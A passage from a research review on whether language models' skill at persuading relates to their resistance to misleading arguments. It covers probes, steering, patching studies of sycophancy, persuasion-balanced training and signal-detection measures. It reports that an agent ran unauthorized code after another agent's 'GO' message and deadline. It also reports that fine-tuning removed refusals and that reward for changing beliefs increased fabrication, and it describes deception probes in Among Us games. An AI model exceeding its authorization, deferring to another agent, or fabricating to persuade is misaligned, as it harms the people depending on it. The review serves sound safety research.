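Training on manipulative text could weaken a model's defences even if persuasive skill does not. Dalmiere and colleagues found a sign of this while preparing their models. They started with a version of Llama that had already been modified to refuse less, but it still declined to make texts more persuasive. After they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, it complied. The websites contained no instructions to obey users, so the training had changed how the model responded to requests as well as the kind of text it wrote.

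The conspiracy theories may have had little to do with the weakened refusals. Panfilov and colleagues needed only about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their attackers' safety training, which they describe as shallow. If safety training is that easy to remove, fine-tuning on other long texts might also weaken refusals. Dalmiere and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary websites, although their collection included pages without conspiracy theories.

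Wei and colleagues' persuader is better evidence that persuasion training can harm a model's conduct, because it began to fabricate much more often when rewarded only for changing beliefs. But a model that fabricates more or refuses less isn't necessarily easier to mislead. For example, it might comply with any request and still answer correctly that Eugen Roth worked in Munich.

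## Do both abilities depend on the same processes inside the model?

Training experiments can show that the two abilities change together, but not why. To find out whether a model uses the same internal process to persuade and to resist persuasion, researchers have to change something inside it and measure both abilities. The process is shared if altering one attention head, or one pattern in the model's activity, changes both. Altering a random part by the same amount should change neither ability, and the model should still write fluently and answer factual questions as accurately as before. Otherwise, the researchers may only have damaged something that every task depends on.

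One experiment would be to strengthen a process that may support both arguing and resisting arguments. If skill at arguing protects a model, this should make the model more persuasive and raise its discernment (d′). If the skill weakens resistance, the model should become more persuasive but accept more misleading arguments. If the abilities are separate, researchers should be able to change either one alone. Existing studies cover only parts of this experiment.

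### Decoding and changing a model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers use these activations to compute the next token.

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. They run the model over texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive messages, and save the activations *h* from one layer. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the following probability is high for deceptive messages and low for honest ones:

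probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect sorting. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied the same measure to the *Bad News* ratings.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection. Training takes no labels, but researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for. They usually do this by looking at the passages in which the feature is most active, so its description is an informed guess.

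Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) averaged a model's activations over validating remarks in a negotiation ("That makes sense from your perspective") and over dismissive ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations of the last 15 tokens. Steering often fails, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that it works better when examples differ from their opposites in a consistent direction. Persuasion may be hard to steer because citing an expert and telling a sad story have little in common. Sparse autoencoders don't solve the problem, since *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple methods outperformed them.

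A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), activations from late in a model's reasoning predicted how decisively it would choose an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. But steering towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Even replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another run produced the other run's action only 20.8% of the time.

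### Probes for persuasion and deception

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect whether persuasion had succeeded, which tactic the persuader was using (logic, emotion or credibility) and the persuadee's personality. The training conversations came from GPT-4o, with about 100 examples of each kind. They then tested the probes on conversations between GPT models and on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

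In the conversations between models, the probe for success was perfectly accurate by the second-last turn, around when the persuadee usually announced a decision. In the conversations between people, it was most accurate in the middle, when people typically said whether they would donate, and less accurate once they moved on to practical details and goodbyes. It also wrongly counted a friendly "Have a nice day!" as a sign of success. The probe therefore seems to detect the persuadee stating a decision rather than how an argument changes their mind. Asking the same Llama model directly also worked best at about the same turns.

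The other probes are harder to assess. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly about tactics (kappa = 0.33), so Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano as the reference. The tactics probe matched GPT-4.1-Nano more closely than Llama's own answers did. For personality, no method was best on every trait.

Llama's activations came from reading finished transcripts, not from making arguments or responding to them. The researchers also didn't alter the activations. Their results show that even a small model represents some information about persuasion, but not that it uses this information when persuading or resisting.

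Golechha and Garriga-Alonso studied the speaker's side in their *Among Us* games. They ran Phi-4 on each player's instructions and output and applied probes to the activations from a middle layer. Probes trained on examples of a model pretending to be honest or dishonest detected deception in the game with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. But nearly all the deception came from impostors, whose instructions state their role, so the probes may partly have detected the role. The probes also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

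The probes failed to separate true from false answers to general questions when nobody had told the model to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the model wasn't trying to deceive. When they gave Phi-4 the beginning of a false answer saying that crossing your eyes for too long makes them get stuck, it wrote instead that the eyes would get tired and sore. If this explanation is right, the model's internal activity when deceiving differs from its activity when noticing a falsehood, and a listener mainly needs to notice falsehoods.

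The researchers also tested how well features from a sparse autoencoder distinguished impostors from crewmates. A feature described as promoting honesty reached an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception reached 0.851. A feature for "contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, meaning it was usually more active in crewmates than in impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to deception that a player is analysing rather than committing. That would suggest separate processes, since crewmates spend much of the game working out who is lying. But this evidence rests on the description of a single feature, and four features related to honesty scored exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

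Steering Llama 3.3 with the best features did not make impostors more honest. They played as before under weak steering and wrote nonsense such as "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" under strong steering. The features may therefore accompany deception without controlling it. The study also left open whether the activity that accompanies a player's own lies has any role when that player judges someone else's lies.

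### Why listeners give in

Researchers have learned more about how models respond to persuasion through a method called patching. They run a model with and without a misleading message, then copy one component's activity from the run without the message into the run with it. If this restores the right answer, that component helped the message change the answer.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* used this method on four small open models answering multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3 8B, patching a single attention head raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average. Patching only how much the head draws on each word accounted for 42 of these points. The head copies whichever option it draws on most, without weighing the evidence. Earlier heads pick up keywords in the message, such as "Nigeria", and change a value attached to each option, so that the later head draws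 on the wrong option.

The researchers then trained a small adjustment to the heads that mattered most. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 points across the four models, while the models kept at least 95% of the right answers they gave without persuasion. Reversing the adjustment lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. This is strong evidence that these heads cause the models to change their answers, at least when a model has to reply with a single letter and can't reason first. But all the messages argued for wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adjusted model would still accept a valid correction.

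Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's opinion enters the process even earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion begins to affect the computation around layer 12, but the model doesn't select an answer until layer 17. Switching off a few early "opinion heads" removed most of the tendency to agree with wrong opinions, with little loss of accuracy on questions that included no opinion. The later heads select answers whether or not anyone has stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues place the heads from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* in this later group, so those heads probably aren't specific to persuasion.

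The ten most important opinion heads were largely the same when the question had no answer options, when the user objected after the model's first answer, and when the user described an answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were still among the most important. Other heads took part instead, apparently by suppressing the model's original answer. Models can give in through at least two processes, so a process that a model also uses to persuade might protect it against only one kind of pressure.

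Other studies have also changed how often models give in, again with the model as the listener. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) swapped one layer's activations between runs with and without a user's wrong opinion. Depending on the direction of the swap, models agreed with the wrong opinion less often or began to agree with it when no one had stated it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering a few heads in the middle layers made models less likely to abandon right answers when a user disagreed.

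### Lying and giving in

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) comes closest to testing for a shared process, by comparing giving in to a user with lying on instruction. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong user opinions, between true and false statements, and between instructions to be honest and to lie. In twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads for wrong opinions were also top heads for false statements. For instructed lying, which Pandey tested in seven models, the overlap with wrong opinions was between 25% and 74%. About one head per model would overlap by chance.

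In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the attention heads shared by wrong opinions and false statements raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, but barely changed the model's accuracy in judging factual statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model use what it knows to disagree with a user who is wrong. In Phi-4, patching the connections from shared heads removed nearly all of the difference between the normal and altered runs, for both giving in and lying when instructed to.

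This supports the first step in the protective view, because the models seem to use some of the same information about what is true both to lie and to resist a falsehood. Chen and colleagues likewise think that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. But on questions of opinion, which have no factual answer, switching off the heads had small and inconsistent effects. Models often used the same heads for these questions, but the heads' output was nearly unrelated to their output for factual errors. Switching off the shared heads also did not have the expected effect in models with 70 billion weights, probably because other parts of the network can do the same work.

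Lying on instruction is also much simpler than persuading, because the model only has to state a falsehood, without supporting it or winning anyone over. To test persuasion, researchers could switch off Pandey's heads while a model writes misleading arguments, and measure how many of them a fixed listener accepts. They could then switch off the same heads while the model judges arguments it didn't write. This would be harder than existing patching studies, which mostly measure the probability of a single letter or word, because a persuasive message can run to hundreds of tokens.

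The test would also need to include sound arguments. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses a suitable control to study a different problem, in which a model overlooks a constraint on what it should do. The researchers count a patch as a repair only if it changes the model's decision when the constraint applies and leaves the decision nearly unchanged when the constraint is removed. The equivalent for persuasion would be a patch that makes a model reject misleading arguments without making it reject sound ones.

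### Reasoning in both roles

Both abilities could also depend on written reasoning, since a model can use it to build an argument or to examine one. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to talk one another out of correct answers to test questions. Three of the models could work with or without a reasoning stage.

Reasoning made these three harder to mislead. It lowered the persuader's success rate by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. Sending their reasoning also helped persuaders, raising their success rate by 21 points on average. Zhao and colleagues call this benefit to both sides "Persuasion Duality".

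However, reasoning without sending it hardly helped the persuaders. It changed the success rate by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text, using the same length for the padding, random tokens and repeated conclusion:

| Text sent along with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
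| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Sending meaningless padding increased the persuader's success about four fifths as much as sending real reasoning did. The content still mattered, because sending another model's reasoning, which could contradict the argument, made the persuader less successful than sending no padding or reasoning.

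Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention weights, which measure how much weight a model gives each earlier token. When Qwen2.5-7B was the listener, each token of the persuader's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. When the researchers hid the key words of the conclusion, a listener that had accepted the claim no longer accepted it. They describe this evidence as diagnostic rather than causal. A model can attend to a word without relying on it, and hiding the conclusion also hides the answer the listener is supposed to adopt.

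Even if the explanation is right, it covers only the listener's side. It could explain why repeating a conclusion works, but not why a listener benefits from its own reasoning. The two gains seem to have different causes. A listener can use reasoning to check its answer, while a persuader seems to benefit because listeners respond to long messages. More capable models were harder to persuade but hardly more persuasive, which fits the view that the abilities are separate. All the factual arguments were for wrong answers, so the reasoning may have made listeners more stubborn rather than more discerning.

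### Knowledge that models have but don't use

During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, an AI agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent ran unauthorized code. Robinson and colleagues describe this incident in an October 2026 revision of *Under the Influence*, where they test vigilance in more realistic tasks than Sokoban. In these tasks, an agent has to find a safe download among websites that carry viruses, choose the best deal among listings that include a scam, or pick the code change that fixes a security flaw.

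The researchers tested six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, with GPT-5 as the adviser. Without advice, the models completed 71% of the tasks on average. Harmful advice lowered that average by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. A model's score without advice didn't significantly predict its score with harmful advice.

When asked, the models could often tell that the advice was bad. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), and the average was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. They conclude that the models are able to evaluate advice but trust advisers naively. However, the ratings for harmful and helpful advice must have overlapped a good deal. If there were about as many of each kind, the reported test statistic implies that a harmful recommendation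 would be rated higher than a helpful one at least a quarter of the time.

To make agents use these evaluations, the researchers built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that queries the model several times and combines the answers:

1. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice.
2. Another query rates this action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's words. Call the rating *v*.
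3. A third query chooses an action without any knowledge of the advice.
4. The program uses *v* to update λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5.
5. The program compares λ with τ, the model's estimated success rate without advice. If the two actions differ, it takes the recommended one only when λ is higher.

For the update, the program first uses Bayes' rule to compute *p*, the probability that the adviser is helpful, and then moves λ part of the way towards it:

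p = (1 + v) × λ / ((1 + v) × λ + (1 − v) × (1 − λ))

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

Suppose τ is 0.7 and the recommended action gets a rating of −0.6. Then *p* is 0.2 and λ falls to 0.41, so the program takes the model's own choice. If the rating is +0.6, λ rises to 0.59, which is still too low for the program to follow the advice. On a first decision, the program would follow advice only if its rating were above 0.89. The shopping and coding tasks involve only one decision, so an adviser has no chance to earn more trust.

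Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple reminder in the agent's instructions that advice may be helpful or manipulative. Their averages imply these success rates:

| | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Advice alone | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Advice with reminder | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Advice with harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |

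The harness prevented most of the harm from bad advice but also removed most of the benefit of good advice. If harmful and helpful advisers were equally common, an agent that ignored all of them would do slightly better than one using the harness. Robinson and colleagues explain that the models already do well without advice, so there is little reason for the harness to follow it.

The experiment is good evidence that models can fail to use what they know, as the protective view's defenders suggest. But the unused knowledge was about the task, such as which listing was a scam, not necessarily about persuasion. GPT-5 was always the adviser, so we can't tell from the study whether the more persuasive models had more knowledge to use. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the models to trust others by rewarding them for satisfying users, which is close to the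 compliance explanation.

The reminder raised the models' success rate by 18.1 points when the adviser was harmful but lowered it by 15.6 points when the adviser was helpful, so it mostly made them more suspicious of any advice. If the models also had unused knowledge of persuasion, the reminder should have helped them separate good advice from bad.

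## Does resisting arguments mean judging them well or ignoring them?

A model that never changes its answer resists every misleading argument, but it also ignores every good one, and it needs no skill at arguing to do this. Whether skill at arguing helps a model therefore depends on whether researchers measure its resistance to misleading arguments or its ability to tell them from good ones.

Skill at arguing could also raise resistance in two quite different ways. If a model uses it to find flaws, its discernment (d′) will rise. If it uses it to defend whatever it already believes, its response bias (c) will rise instead. The competing views predict the following for models that argue better:

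| View | d′ | c | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill protects | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Skill weakens, through self-persuasion | Falls on topics the model has argued | Little change | Depends on the side it argued |
| Skill weakens, through defence of existing answers | Falls or stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| Compliance produces both persuasiveness and susceptibility | Little change | Falls | Falls |
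| The abilities are separate | No change | No change | No change |

### Training a model to accept as well as resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced persuasion-balanced training, which rewards a model both for refusing misleading arguments and for accepting valid corrections. They took their training examples from conversations between two small models:

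1. Both models answer a trivia question, such as which singer recorded three James Bond themes, without seeing each other's answer.
2. They then take turns. On a persuader's turn, the program generates several messages, which appeal to logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility. On a persuadee's turn, it generates one reply that tends to accept and one that tends to resist.
3. Each message starts its own branch, so the conversation grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
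4. The program scores every message, starting from the ends of the branches.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring of two alternative replies more probable.

The score is

score = (1 if the message gives the right answer, otherwise 0) + the scores of all messages that directly follow it

A reply that sticks to the right answer, Shirley Bassey, therefore scores well if it also persuades the other model. The comparison yields an example of resisting persuasion when the model being persuaded was right, and an example of accepting it when that model was wrong. Resisting examples were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the two.

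One study trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B on examples of resisting persuasion, examples of accepting it, or both. On a standard test of misinformation, the original model adopted false claims 61% of the time. Resist-only training did best on this test, lowering the rate to 15%, while training on both lowered it to 23% and accept-only training raised it to 86%.

A second test contained equal numbers of misleading arguments and valid corrections. The last two columns convert its results to d′ and c, treating every wrong final answer after a misleading argument as an acceptance:

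| Training | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | – | – |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.34 | +0.18 |

Balanced training made the model slightly more cautious, but most of its improvement was in discernment. The resist-only row has no d′ because some of those models had learned to refuse to answer at all, which counts as a wrong answer in both halves of the test. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, shows more clearly what resist-only training does. It kept 65% of its right answers instead of 25%, but accepted only 22% of corrections instead of 66%. Unless refusals distort these figures too, the whole gain was caution, since d′ went from −0.26 to −0.38. (A negative d′ means that a model accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones.)

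Balanced training also helped in discussions with a weaker partner. When the original 70B model discussed questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the pair's accuracy was about 75% if the smaller model answered first, but 69% if the larger one did. The model that answers first is also the first to read the other's case, so when the larger model went first, it was often talked out of right answers. With balanced training, accuracy was 75% if the smaller model went first and 73% if the larger one did.

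### Which gains are only caution

Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison across more models with DuET-PD, their framework of dialogues that try to mislead or correct a model. The model answers a multiple-choice question about professional knowledge or safety, then reads three messages arguing for a different answer. Each safety question has only one safe option. The researchers repeat the question after each message. The messages either repeat the claim without support or use one of six techniques, such as evidence or an appeal to emotion.

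After three misleading messages, GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions was 27.32%. That figure includes questions it got wrong from the start. It had answered 56% correctly and kept about half of those answers, which still made it the most resistant of the nine models on these questions. Converting the results gives a less flattering comparison with its smaller sibling:

| Model and questions | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | d′ | c |
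|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 49% | 85% | 1.02 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, knowledge | 29% | 96% | 1.24 | −1.18 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 88% | 26% | 0.52 | +0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, safety | 76% | 64% | 1.05 | +0.17 |

GPT-4o was more resistant on both sets of questions, but only because it was more reluctant to change any answer. Its lower d′ doesn't prove it was worse at judging arguments, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be the hardest to talk it out of. Each model was also corrected on its own mistakes, so the two models faced different questions.

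Comparing training methods on a single model reduces this problem. Tan and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B: instructing it to be cautious and weigh the evidence, training it on refutations of misleading messages, and adding examples of accepting corrections to that training.

| Remedy and questions | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, knowledge | 3% | 99% | 0.41 | −2.03 |
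| Instruction, knowledge | 5% | 99% | 0.57 | −1.91 |
| Resist-only training, knowledge | 93% | 14% | 0.44 | +1.29 |
| Balanced training, knowledge | 26% | 89% | 0.62 | −0.94 |
| None, safety | 6% | 72% | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| Instruction, safety | 19% | 87% | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| Resist-only training, safety | 99% | 1% | 0.22 | +2.36 |
| Balanced training, safety | 86% | 70% | 1.62 | +0.27 |

On knowledge questions, resist-only training raised resistance by 90 percentage points but did not change discernment. Balanced training also worked mainly by making the model more cautious on these questions. It raised discernment (d′) by 0.2, but this gain is hard to interpret because *Represented but misread* found that d′ changed by 0.14 on average even in experiments meant to change only a model's bias.

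On safety questions, balanced training seems to have taught the model to tell good arguments from bad ones, but the right answer to these questions is always the safe one, so the model may have just learned to prefer safe options. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%, which fits that explanation. The higher accuracy also left only about 50 mistakes on which to test whether the model accepted corrections.

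### Judging the argument or the answer

A high d′ doesn't show that a model has examined the argument. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy when their balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, using the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model switched when the proposed answer was more plausible to it than its own, a comparison it could make without reading the reasons.

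Tan and colleagues found similar results. For the seven open models, repeating a wrong answer without any argument changed 76% of right answers, at least as many as any of the six techniques. The two GPT-4o models did respond to arguments. With bare repetition, they accepted an average of 78% of right claims and 32% of wrong ones, which converts to a d′ of 1.24. When the messages cited evidence, they accepted 86% and 41%, which converts to a d′ of 1.30. The evidence made the models readier to accept any claim (c fell from −0.16 to −0.42) but barely improved their ability to tell right claims from wrong ones. This casts doubt on Tan and colleagues' suggestion that such models can engage with the substance of what they read.

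This casts some doubt on the protective view, which holds that a skilled persuader recognizes the flaws in an argument. If discernment in these tests comes mostly from subject knowledge, practice at constructing arguments would add little to it. A test on questions where the model can only guess the answer would show whether it can judge an argument on its merits.

### Judging the source

A listener can also ask what the speaker stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with a formula for how a speaker values the outcome of a recommendation:

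joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Suppose a speaker earns a commission worth 10 by recommending a product that would cost the listener 2. A close friend with a λ of 0.9 gets a joint reward of −0.8 and stays silent. A stranger with a λ of 0.2 gets 7.6 and recommends it. The listener can therefore take a friend's recommendation as evidence that the product is good, but learns almost nothing about it from a stranger's.

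In the controlled test, models read recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four kinds of speaker, from strangers to romantic partners, who had incentives of up to $1,000. The models rated each speaker's trustworthiness, the incentive and the recommended option. Wu and colleagues then calculated how a rational listener with the same views of the speakers would rate the options. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with this prediction at 0.91 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.85. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse, at 0.71 and 0.33.

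The researchers repeated the test with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removing the brand names. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B all fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but to no more than 0.31. With that sentence added, models generally did better on short segments than on long ones, so other details may have distracted them from the motive.

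These correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, not whether it picked out the good products. Discounting every paid recommendation is also a crude way to judge products, because companies sponsor good ones too. But the results do show that models apply some knowledge in a simple setting and neglect it in a realistic one, and the protective view depends on this being possible.

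Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a similar failure with news sources. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named outlet gave a different figure. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount whether the outlet was reliable or not. Yet they rated the outlets' reliability with moderate accuracy when asked (a correlation of 0.41 with expert-based ratings), so they had some of the knowledge needed to tell the outlets apart.

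GPT-5, the most resistant model in that study, kept 92% of its right answers. But when one claim would have improved its answer more than another, GPT-5 changed its answer more in response to the better claim only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The claims came without reasons, so GPT-5 could judge them only by what it already knew.

### When there is no right answer

In many disputes nobody can say which arguments are misleading. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or settings acted as judge. The researchers took a judge's persuadability from how often the better advocate won, whichever side it argued:

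persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against another, the judge gets a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means it made no difference who argued the case. Neither a score of 0 nor a very high score is ideal, since a court should listen to good arguments without letting the more skilful lawyer decide the outcome.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score. It seems to have been hard to persuade in the two-sided trials because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger, rather than because it formed its own view of each case. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict 58% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it read an argument only for the side it had decided against, it switched in 82% of cases, compared with 7–11% for Gemini. A model can therefore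 score as resistant without judging the arguments or holding firmly to an answer.

With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision in 11% of cases when it read only the opposing argument. It switched in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision, so that the argument came as a user's objection. The legal argument was the same both times, so the difference suggests compliance more than an effect of the argument's content.

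### Newer models

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured d′ and c directly in seven models in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently, then had a simulated user disagree, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. The user insisted, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a source. The source was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

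Only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were good at telling right users from wrong ones. The other five models were small or older, so the study can't show whether other leading models do as well. Citing invented sources made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling right users from wrong ones, although a model that recognized the sources as invented could have used them as a warning. Instructing models to change an answer only if they could verify the reason mostly made them more reluctant to change, and helped only one better distinguish right users from wrong ones.

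Giving in on answers also didn't predict giving in on actions. When the same models worked as customer-support agents, five never changed an account without the required verification, and some of those five had readily abandoned right answers. The agents could check each request against a clear rule and a system message that reported whether the user had passed verification, but models often have nothing similar to check a disputed fact against.

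Time to reason may help a model tell valid objections from wrong ones. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model's reply is cut short, giving in to wrong users and correcting real mistakes behave like a single tendency to change answers, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model can finish reasoning, the two separate, and it corrects mistakes more often than it gives in. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) found something similar in GPT-5 on one of the paper's two questions. At the lowest reasoning setting, the model never gave in to a wrong rebuttal, so a test of resistance alone would have favoured that setting, but its stubbornness score was 0.76, compared with at most 0.05 at higher settings.

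Teaching a model about manipulation can help as well. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true and false claims after reading briefings on misinformation. In both models, the fullest briefing produced the widest gap between the ratings of true and false claims. But GPT-4o-mini sorted the claims no better with that briefing than with one on strategy alone, so part of its wider gap came from more extreme ratings. The study is some of the best support for the protective view's claim that knowing manipulation tactics can improve discernment, which is still disputed for people who play inoculation games. However, the models read about the tactics in a prompt rather than learning them by persuading anyone.

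### Discernment and persuasiveness in the same models

No study appears to have measured both d′ and persuasiveness in the same models. The Sokoban study, an earlier version of *Under the Influence*, comes closest because it tested the same five models as both advisers and players, and gave players credit for using good advice and for ignoring bad advice. But its vigilance score doesn't separate discernment from response bias. In the later version, Robinson and colleagues used more realistic tasks but only one adviser, GPT-5, so they couldn't compare the persuasiveness of the six models they tested. Suttle and Lillis used three models as both advocates and judges, but without right answers to check against, they couldn't measure discernment.

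Adding a persuasion test to Basta and colleagues' procedure would not be enough to fill this gap, because the result would depend on which test the researchers chose. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. Refusals, which occurred mostly on tasks that called for manipulation, lowered agreement between the tests by about a quarter.

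Scores on tests of honest persuasion correlated moderately with one another, and most also correlated with general capability. Discernment probably correlates with capability too. Dong and colleagues found that larger models in a family were usually better at recognizing when to act, but two releases of the same 24-billion-weight Mistral model had opposite response biases. Researchers comparing models would therefore have to control for capability. If they used manipulation tests, they would also have to distinguish models that can't manipulate from those that refuse to.
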